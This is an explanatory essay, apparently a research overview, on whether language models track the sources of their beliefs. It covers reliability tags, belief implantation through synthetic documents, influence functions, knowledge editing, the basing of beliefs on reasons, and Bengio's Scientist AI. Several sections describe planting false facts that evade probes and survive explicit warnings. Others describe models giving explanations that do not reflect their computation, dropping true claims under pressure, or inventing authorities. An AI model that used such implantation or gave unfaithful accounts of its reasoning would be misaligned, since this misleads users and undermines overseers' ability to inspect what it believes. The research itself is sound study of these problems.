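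In a second stage, the model saw new definitions, some with one tag and some with the other, and no questions. It later answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and because the tags were random strings, it could only have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small, first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and was stronger in larger models. It depended on how well the tag predicted reliability, and disappeared when the tag predicted nothing.

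The gradients may partly explain this. After the first stage, the gradient for a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradients for questions about the same string, so a step that helped the model predict the definition also helped it answer the questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what causes this alignment. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a higher-level explanation, in which a model infers that a source is reliable because this would account for the rest of its training data.

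While the model answered questions about a string, the researchers also used probes to try to read from its activations which tag had introduced that string. In the main experiment, where the tag came first in each definition, the probes did no better than chance. They succeeded only when the string came before the tag. A failed probe is weak evidence, but this result suggests that a model can learn more from a trusted source without recording which beliefs came from that source. If Alice turned out to have flipped a coin, such a model could learn less from her in future, but it couldn't find the claims it had already accepted from her.

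However, on one test, which asked directly who a string referred to, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked even better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag worked better when they combined the two stages.

Real web pages don't have reliability tags, but where a page comes from still helps a model predict its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given each page's web address during training needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion. Adding quality scores or topic labels did not noticeably speed up training.

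### Implanting false facts

A stronger test of how source affects learning is to give a model thousands of documents that all presuppose something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false facts of four kinds, mostly using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Conflict with what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
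| Before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

They compared three ways of implanting each fact:

- Prompting: They had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one.
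- Mechanistic editing: They broke the story behind the fact into single sentences and altered the weights directly to change each association.
- Synthetic document finetuning: They generated about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the fact was true, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test how general the new belief was, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false fact in most cases, except when it was egregiously false. Mechanistic editing usually failed to make models use it.

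The researchers challenged the belief in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. More reasoning also did little to change the belief. In a separate test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B changed its position in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning.

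The egregious facts were less firmly established. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the umbrella test from the first section, the model partly believes the law.

An ordinary truth probe classified most facts implanted by either prompting or documents as true, and the facts they replaced as false. But prompted models abandoned their claims easily, so passing this probe is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and also included 20 true facts in the test that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested them on the one left out.

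These adversarial probes caught most of the false facts, but they missed all the document-implanted facts about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The probes found no single direction that separated these plausible implants from real knowledge. One would expect this if the weights had no readable record of where the facts came from, or at least none that carried over between topics.

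Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected a trace of training rather than disbelief. One probe relied partly on features that track how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often. The researchers tried to rule out such cues by implanting true facts in the same way, but they acknowledge that a probe can distinguish a fact without the model disbelieving it.

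The models also had little ability to identify what the researchers had taught them. When a model was trained only on the documents and then asked what false information it had recently learned, it sometimes named the right topic. But it named the topic about as often when asked what *true* information it had recently learned, probably because the topic was prominent in its activations. Mixing web pages into the training text and starting each document with a fixed tag nearly eliminated these answers.

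Such a model can still name a source, though not the real one. One set of documents claimed that financial traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence, and credited the discovery to a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi. The trained model later cited her research when asked to improve a trading program. It had learned the account of the claim's origin in the documents, which is different from recording that it learned the claim from those documents.

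All 40,000 documents came from one description of a false world, so they were closer to one report copied thousands of times, as in the earlier example, than to independent reports. Yet variety among the copies made the belief deeper. When the researchers replaced the documents with the same number of paraphrases of the description, models answered direct questions just as well but were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found that repeating a single statement taught a 4-billion-parameter model to recite a fact but not to use it flexibly, even with eight times as much training. In ordinary text, variety is some evidence that sources are independent, but generated text can easily fool a model that relies on variety.

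### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also changed the apparent source of the documents. One version attributed the claims to real, respected people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. These changes had little effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic.

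This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models learn more from reliable sources. One difference is that the random tags predicted whether a definition would help with other training text. In the synthetic documents, every source supported the same story, so the names had no such predictive value. Perhaps models discount a source only after training in which doing so improved their predictions. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models can rank sources within a prompt, consistently preferring the more credible one when two conflict.

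In some experiments, every document began with a warning. One warning stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another also listed which parts were false. A third introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When asked, the models easily recognised from the warnings that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet after training on them, the models believed the plausible and subtle claims about as strongly as if there had been no warning, and only their belief in the egregious ones weakened.

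Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but it still changed its beliefs when the researchers trained it on them. First training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique made no difference either.

A possible reason is that a model recognises false documents when it answers a question, while training only adjusts the weights to make the next token more probable. The gradient for "450°F" raises the probability of "450°F" whether or not the text above it contains a warning. A model could in principle learn the claim only as something that fake documents contain. This partly happened for the egregious facts, but the model learned the other claims without connecting them to the warning that they were false.

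One condition did keep the claim separate. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on generated conversations between a user and an assistant, each beginning with an instruction that described the facts as false but told the assistant to pretend they were true. The trained model didn't believe the facts once the instruction was removed. When the same instruction introduced documents instead of conversations, it weakened belief but didn't fully prevent it. The researchers suggest that the training changed a part of the model responsible for role-play, but this is a guess because they didn't look for such a part.

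The size of the training steps can also affect how strongly a model ties a claim to its label. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that each followed a tag containing the relevant false fact. With the smallest step size they used, the model accepted the facts only when the tag was present. With steps two or four times as large, it began to accept them without the tag too.

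Sutradhar and Roger wanted to train a single model to treat any fact inside a tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. Before training, the model almost always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a tagged fact, and on simple questions it used the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000, even though the test facts were new to it. In some answers it invented authorities for the claim. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal states, and found no sign that it regarded the tagged facts as false. Training had made the model worse at reporting where a claim came from, but its belief was not as deep as in models trained on documents about the specific fact, which gave way less readily when challenged.

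### Reconstructing the source from outside

If the model can't say which documents taught it a fact, researchers with the training data can try to work it out. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. That would take a full training run for every document, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. The influence of a training document *z* on an answer *q* is

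influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The gradient ∇L(*z*) describes how training on the document changes the weights, and ∇L(*q*) describes which changes in the weights would affect the answer. If the two point in similar directions, the document made the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Dividing by H reduces the importance of weights that the rest of the data constrains tightly.

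For example, suppose there are only two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 1. If the document's gradient is (2, 1) and the answer's is (1, 3), the influence is

(1 × 2) / 4 + (3 × 1) / 1 = 3.5

A real model has too many weights to compute H exactly, so every practical method approximates it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens. Removing one document at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If ten thousand documents give Paris as the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they are the reason for the model's answer. Doyle found the same problem with defining a reason as a belief whose removal would also remove the conclusion.

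The documents that most influence a model when it states a fact often don't state that fact themselves, contrary to what researchers expected. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied influence functions to the pre-training of a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary text search was better than influence functions at finding documents that stated a fact, although the two sets of documents overlapped more as models improved. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a later study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters found a supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

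Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and examined the ten most influential sentences for each fact. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both things in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", probably because the scoring method gives extra weight to very short texts. A sentence that mentions only Paris is not evidence that Paris is the capital of France, but it can still make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a city.

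Part of this mismatch is measurement error. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents taught each fact. TRAK, a common attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when fifty did. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced its success to almost nothing.

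The main trouble was that a few tokens in each document carried the evidence, while the methods averaged over all of them. The usual training loss made this worse. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.99, the factor in front is 0.01. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the words that express it count towards a document's influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues dropped this factor and scored each document only by its most influential tokens. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

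But measurement error can't be the whole explanation, because Sindlinger and colleagues also retrained their models with supporting text removed. They considered 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia had at least ten sentences naming both things the fact relates. The small model had learned 20.5% of these facts, or about 660. They then removed all the sentences they could find that named both things, along with many that named only one. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, but this understates the effect. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts the first model had learned and kept about 400, but it also got some right that the first model had missed, partly because the removal took out competing wrong answers.

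The filter may have missed sentences that used unfamiliar names. Some correct answers may come from related facts, or from a general preference for common names, such as answering "France" whenever a question asks for a country. In each of these cases, a list of the documents that state the fact would not explain why the model gives the answer. If the cause is a preference for common names, the model also has no good reason for its answer.

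## Whether a belief stays tied to the reasons for it

A preference for common names can cause a correct answer without being a reason to believe it. Someone can also have a good reason for a belief but hold it because of something else. Suppose a man has read a reliable forecast of rain, but expects rain only because a fortune cookie predicted it. If the forecast changed, he would still expect rain.

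According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the basing relation holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* separates such reasons from mere causes with the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has the beliefs, but it isn't her reason for them.

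Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) describes several accounts of the link between a belief and the reasons for it. On the dispositional account, a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Evans defends a version of this account in *The problem of the basing relation*, starting from the observation that beliefs "stand or fall with their bases". On another account, the link depends on what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs.

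These accounts suggest two tests for a language model. Researchers can change the support for a belief and check whether the belief changes, or they can ask the model what supported the belief and compare its reply with what produced the answer. The first test can mislead when a belief has two independent reasons, because removing one leaves the other to support it. The second can mislead because a model is trained on so many explanations that it can write a plausible one for almost any answer.

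### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the internal support for an answer given by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorised that "Austin" completes sentences like this one.

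The researchers built a replacement model that imitates Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. They used it to diagram which features promoted which others, then tested the diagram on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named the capitals of other states. The researchers also found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

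In a similar medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and Claude suggested asking her about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. Suppressing those features made Claude suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

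In both cases the answer changed when an unstated intermediate conclusion changed. This is good evidence that a transformer can base one judgment on another, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

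### Editing a fact and its consequences

The Dallas experiment changed the model's activations only for a single prompt. Suppose researchers instead edit a model's weights so that it places Rome in France. At least three of its other answers should then change:

- The Colosseum is in France.
- The main language of Rome is French.
- The head of state of the country that contains Rome is the president of France.

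Editing one fact about a city in a model should change the answers that depend on that fact and leave unrelated answers the same, such as which river runs through the city. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and tested how well the editing methods of the time handled them. Average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, even though they counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. It worked better to leave the weights unchanged and start the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact.

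Editing methods still have trouble with ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, two of which Cohen and colleagues had already tested, on GPT-J, a model from 2021. On average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed did so, and the edits disturbed about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The paper's own method did better on Llama 3 8B, which adopted 96% of the edited facts but only 58% of the consequences on the hardest of three measures. The best rival method scored 49% on that measure. The paper's method works out related facts in advance and edits them too, so these scores don't show that the model drew the consequences itself.

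*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact turned correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away, and that larger models were less stable at long distances.

### Why an edited fact fails to spread

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) traced one cause of these failures to the kind of intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues swapped. If training teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, the model answers "Japan" when asked for her country. But when it is asked for the head of state of her country and doesn't write out any steps, it often names her old country's head of state or just answers "Japan".

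Shi tested three models on 213 questions of this type. The models recalled the edited facts 97% to 100% of the time, but did much worse when they had to reason from them. The table compares their accuracy with how often the original models could combine the same kinds of facts from their own knowledge.

| Model | Own knowledge | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
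| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

In its middle layers, the model begins to use the woman's country for the second step. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model output "Japan" but hardly changes its internal state at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". At a late layer of Qwen2.5, this state was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 23% before.

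Shi's method therefore adds a term to the training loss:

‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

Here *h* is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the woman's name, and *e* is the original model's state when given "This is about Japan". Reducing this term makes the description of her country affect later layers as Japan itself would. Another term keeps the descriptions of other people's countries unchanged.

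Interventions support this explanation. In a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, Qwen2.5 was 21% to 28% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning and several other methods. Replacing only the intermediate state with the original model's state for the new answer raised its accuracy to about 55%. Putting the old answer's state back into repaired models lowered their accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%.

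The second step of reasoning was therefore mostly intact, but fine-tuning had changed what the model said without changing the premise it reasoned from. But the implanted facts described in the previous section did spread to many consequences when the training documents were numerous and varied. Writing out its reasoning can also help a model, because it can state the new fact and then read it back. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores updates in a separate memory, reports nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method when models reason step by step.

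### What rational revision would require

Rome's move to France has some certain consequences, but most new information only makes other things more or less likely. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If a person's occupation depends on which school they attended, the reasoner computes

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), over all schools

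Suppose 60% of graduates of school A become architects and 10% of graduates of school B do. A reasoner who thinks there is a 95% chance that a woman graduated from A and a 5% chance that she graduated from B should give a 57.5% chance that she is an architect. If an edit swaps the probabilities of the two schools, the chance that she is an architect should fall to 12.5%.

Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about an invented world where some facts made others more likely, then edited facts in the model. The model reproduced the edited facts every time. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time. It often failed even to label a newly learned sentence "true". The model was tiny and had not learned basic logic, so the 1% figure is not a guide to current models.

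Their conceptual objections have held up better. The right response to new information depends on what the model already believes, which researchers rarely check. An edit also usually comes without a source, so it's unclear how much evidence it represents. Hase and colleagues had to decide this themselves, for example by counting an edit as a thousand observations. Sometimes even an ideal reasoner would not know what to conclude. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else.

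Hase and colleagues also question whether a few steps of fine-tuning should count as belief revision. Pre-training uses a fixed collection of text, so it never requires a model to update an old belief properly when the facts change. A model might still learn something about revision from stories and arguments in which people change their minds, but fine-tuning would not necessarily make use of it.

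### Taking a reason away

Editing adds a new belief, whereas the example of Alice, who turned out to have flipped a coin, requires withdrawing a belief when its support disappears. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tested this with short logic problems. A model read some premises and judged whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain, then read revised premises and judged the conclusion again.

Qwen3-1.7B always updated correctly when the revision added support for the conclusion, but never when it removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. Qwen3-4B also failed every time support was removed, while Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, succeeded in two-thirds of those cases. The smallest model was correct when support was removed, but only because it answered "uncertain" to every revised problem. That answer is correct in those cases because losing a reason for a claim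 doesn't make the claim false.

This is the most direct evidence here that models can keep a conclusion after its support is removed, but it is limited. Dhanda used only 20 or 30 problems per model, and the models were very small and had to answer without reasoning first. The original premises and the model's first answer also stayed in the conversation, so a model may have copied its earlier answer rather than failed to understand the change. Much larger models that reason before answering may do better.

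### What a model says its reasons were

Lindsey and colleagues also compared an explanation with the computation behind it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum as roughly 92, and another looked up the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. Combining the two gave the model's answer, 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method, which schools teach, is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. But the researchers found that Claude had used the same parallel paths to do the addition, with no carrying. They suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to do arithmetic by a separate process.

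Claude could therefore justify its belief without being able to report what the belief is based on. People who recall that 6 + 9 = 15 can't describe how their memory works either, but they can usually say that they remembered the answer.

Choices allow a broader test of stated reasons, because several considerations can favour the same option. In June 2026, researchers had language models choose between pairs of invented profiles that differed on several graded attributes. They fitted a statistical model to each language model's past choices and used it to identify the attribute that best explained a new choice. They then asked the language model which attribute had mattered most. The statistical models predicted new choices well, but the attributes they identified only partly matched the ones the language models named. Changing the order of the prompt didn't remove the mismatch.

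This fits the evidence that models often fail to mention a user's suggestion that changed their answer. The comparison is imperfect because the "actual" reason is inferred from behaviour, and the statistical model could identify the wrong attribute when two attributes favour the same option. Still, the comparison and the addition example both suggest that researchers should not treat a model's stated reasons as a record of its reasoning.

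### Evidence and insistence

A belief that is tied to its reasons should change when the evidence changes, and only then. If a user keeps insisting that X is true, and would insist just as firmly if X were false, the insistence is not evidence either way. The user's original statement may have been evidence, but repeating it adds almost nothing.

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) draw a similar distinction for people who talk to AI systems. They call a change of mind "revision" when new evidence causes it and "drift" when the model's nudging does. The seven older models they tested tended either to encourage drift or to miss revision. The same distinction applies when the user applies pressure and the model changes its answer.

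Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would abandon basic claims when pressed with arguments that offered no evidence against them. The five claims were that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In one conversation, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then used this to make it accept Barcelona as Spain's capital. In others, they argued that a model has only statistical outputs and no real knowledge, so it can't be sure about the Moon landings.

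Some newer models held out longer and resisted tactics that had worked on older ones, but none of the five claims held up in every conversation. Sokol and colleagues were looking for conversations that would break a model's commitment to a claim, and they counted suspending judgment as giving up the claim. Their results show that such conversations exist, but don't establish how common they are or that these claims are as easy to overturn as trivial ones.

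General scepticism about a model's training is a poor reason to abandon one particular claim, because it applies equally to everything the model learned, whether about the shape of the Earth or about Barcelona. A model that gives up only the claim under discussion is responding to the conversation rather than to the argument.

### Beliefs with neighbours

A belief may be more stable if it fits well with other beliefs. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading material to the prompt reduced its accuracy to 33.8%, so giving the same answer every time is weak evidence of a stable belief.

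For each fact, they also asked about several related ones. If the fact was who held a certain post in a mathematics organisation, for example, the neighbouring questions might cover the rest of that person's career. They combined the results into a score:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the corresponding rates for the *m* neighbours. If a model always answers the main question and two of four neighbours correctly, and answers each of the other two correctly half the time, the score is about 0.71.

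The researchers then showed four models a discussion of the question among other AI agents, and compared facts in the top and bottom 35% by score. The models had answered every main question correctly beforehand. In three of them, accuracy fell by 16 to 19 percentage points for the high-scoring facts and by 26 to 29 points for the low-scoring ones. In the fourth, which was trained to reason at length, it fell by 11 and 23 points respectively.

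This favours the coherence theory's idea that beliefs can support one another without a record of where each came from. But it is only a correlation. The model may have learned the well-connected facts more thoroughly, and that might be what protects them, rather than the connections.

Changing the answer in this experiment also isn't always a mistake. If several agents name a different person, that is some evidence that the model is wrong, though much weaker evidence if they copied each other than if they answered independently. In another version, the agents only mentioned true facts about the wrong person, such as details of Leibniz's life before a question whose answer was Newton. Those facts are no reason to change the answer, so a model that switches to Leibniz is reacting to his prominence in the prompt.

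### Whether revision needs stored justifications

People who think good models need explicit records of their reasons predicted that models would often keep a conclusion after losing the reasons for it. The editing experiments and Dhanda's small test support this prediction, at least for small models. The Dallas experiment points the other way, because no stored justification linked Texas to Austin, yet the answer changed when the intermediate step did. Shi likewise improved revision by changing the premise that later layers read, without recording what depended on it.

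In these cases, the model can revise a conclusion without a record of the reasons for it because it derives the conclusion again each time. The travel program needs a stored link from "the museum is open on Mondays" to "Monday is a good day to visit" because it stores the second claim as a separate belief instead of working it out whenever someone asks.

Language models both store conclusions and work them out when needed. Their training text contains conclusions as well as premises, so they can memorise a conclusion without deriving it, as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin suggests. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and researchers edited only that fact in the model, the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to its capital would lead to Houston, while the shortcut would still favour Austin. To correct the shortcut, the researchers would need to know that it depended on the old capital.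 A record of reasons is therefore most useful for conclusions that a model has stored separately, and much less useful for those it works out when needed.

Some recent systems keep such records outside the model. *Weaver* (2026), a memory system for personalised search, stores the premises behind each conclusion and reassesses the conclusion when one of them changes, unless another complete set of premises still supports it. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks conversations by following recorded links and rejects any statement that depends on a withdrawn premise. The program's proof of correctness covers only the recorded links. If a language model supplies those links by explaining its own reasoning, they may be no more accurate than Claude's account of carrying the 1.

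## Designs that would make sources and truth explicit

Weaver and Grounded Continuation add records to existing language models. Scientist AI would instead train a new model to treat "someone said X" and "X is true" as different statements. It is a design by Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

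### Separating reports from facts

In ordinary pre-training, a rumour and a theorem reach the model in the same form, as text to predict. For Scientist AI, a program would first rewrite the training text into two kinds of record:

- A communication act states that a particular source said something, with details such as the venue and date.
- A factual statement describes the world directly. Only measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results qualify.

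The program would treat anything else as a communication act. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" is true if he did. The rewritten records should therefore all be true, even where the people quoted in them are wrong. Bengio (2025) called this step "truthification" in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The 2026 paper calls it "contextualization".

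A network called the Predictor then learns to answer questions of the form "how probable is *y*, given *x*?" Its target is

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, all the records)

where P starts from broad prior probabilities that favour simpler explanations and updates them on the records by Bayes' rule. Both *x* and *y* can be factual statements that nobody has observed to be true or false. These are latent variables, hidden quantities whose values the Predictor has to infer.

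A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. It can propose any statements, but if the record is of someone asserting X, they must include X itself. The Predictor therefore has to give a probability for X whenever it explains why someone said X.

### One claim through the pipeline

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society's website, which claims that things fall because the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² (claim X).

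The program would record only that the Society's list of frequently asked questions stated X in 2025. The Explainer would have to propose X as a possible explanation, and might add that the Society's members reject ordinary astronomy and need another account of falling. Leaving out that second proposal for simplicity, the probability of the record is

P(record) = P(record | X) × P(X) + P(record | not X) × P(not X)

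If the Society would publish X with probability 0.9 whether or not X was true, the record leaves the odds on X unchanged. A thousand posts copied from the website would not change them either. Bengio makes the same point about popularity in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Even if many people say that the Earth is flat, he argues, the model need not assign that claim a high probability, because the group's psychology and culture may better explain why they say it.

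Gravity readings from many latitudes would count heavily against X if the training data included them as factual statements. Gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, and flat ground accelerating as a single piece would not produce that difference. Observations of a dropped ball would not help, since it would look the same whether the ball fell or the ground rose.

A user could then ask separately whether a claim is true and whether a source makes it. The model should assign a probability near 0 to "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" and near 1 to "The Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward." An ordinary language model can answer both questions too, but nothing in its pre-training marks the first as about the Earth and the second as about the Society.

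Before releasing an answer, surrounding software would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

### What the paper proves

Bengio and colleagues' main result about accuracy is that the Predictor's overconfident answers become vanishingly rare with enough training. Suppose an answer is overconfident when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% but the ideal calculation gives it less than 90%, or when it makes the corresponding mistake near zero. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal probabilities for nearly all the questions people will ask. Every overconfident answer differs from the ideal probability by more than five percentage points, so if large gaps become rare, overconfident answers do too. The proof is valid, but its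 conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

Several other assumptions connect the ideal probabilities with the truth. The prior has to give some weight to a correct causal model of the world, and the data have to keep providing information about it. The best explanations of what people say must usually involve facts about the world, not just other things people say. Statements in factual form must also keep their ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues argue for the last two assumptions but say researchers should test them. "Honest" here means faithful to the ideal probabilities, which can be wrong when the data are misleading or too few, even if every assumption holds.

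A separate theorem concerns safety:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the harm check in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small. They think a serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and their rules forbid training that rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. But they acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice.

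The paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for the rewriting program but gives no finished algorithm, and it specifies which probabilities should minimise the training loss but gives no complete formula for that loss. None of the three papers on LawZero's research page reports results from a trained Predictor. MATS's *LawZero*, a call for research fellows, proposes testing whether the rewriting helps language models generalise. In September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the organisation, LawZero (2026) described Scientist AI as still "being developed".

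### Who certifies the facts

After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked how the system would decide what was true, given that much of the internet is false and attackers could plant text. Bengio answered that the rewriting program would mostly avoid deciding. Where it was unsure, it would record who said what, so a planted lie would only be evidence that somebody had written it. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't protect against an attack on the rewriting program itself.

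It is hard to keep the category of factual statements small. The 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but they are conclusions that scientists drew from many observations, not measurements, program outputs or theorems. Somebody therefore has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to include.

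Later evidence could not correct a false statement entered as fact, because the ideal calculation takes every factual record as certain, much as a premise in a truth maintenance system is always IN. If a faulty thermometer's reading were entered as "the temperature was 20 degrees", the system would keep treating it as certain even after other evidence pointed to the fault. "The thermometer showed 20 degrees" would be safer, because the Predictor could then explain the reading by the fault. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and propose data checks and more cautious answers. Treating instruments as sources, like people, seems a better solution, though it would leave even fewer records that state facts about the world directly.

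### Whether the tag for truth will mean truth

On subjects such as history, psychology and what people want, nearly all the records would be communication acts. The Predictor could learn from physics and mathematics that the factual form means "this is so", but still use it in statements about history to mean "this is what respectable people say".

The main reply to this worry is the rule that X must be among the explanations, which gives the Predictor practice with factual statements on every subject people make claims about. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the ordinary meaning would explain the data most simply. A single fact can account for measurements, paraphrases, translations and reports by many people, while a distorted meaning would fit some and clash with others.

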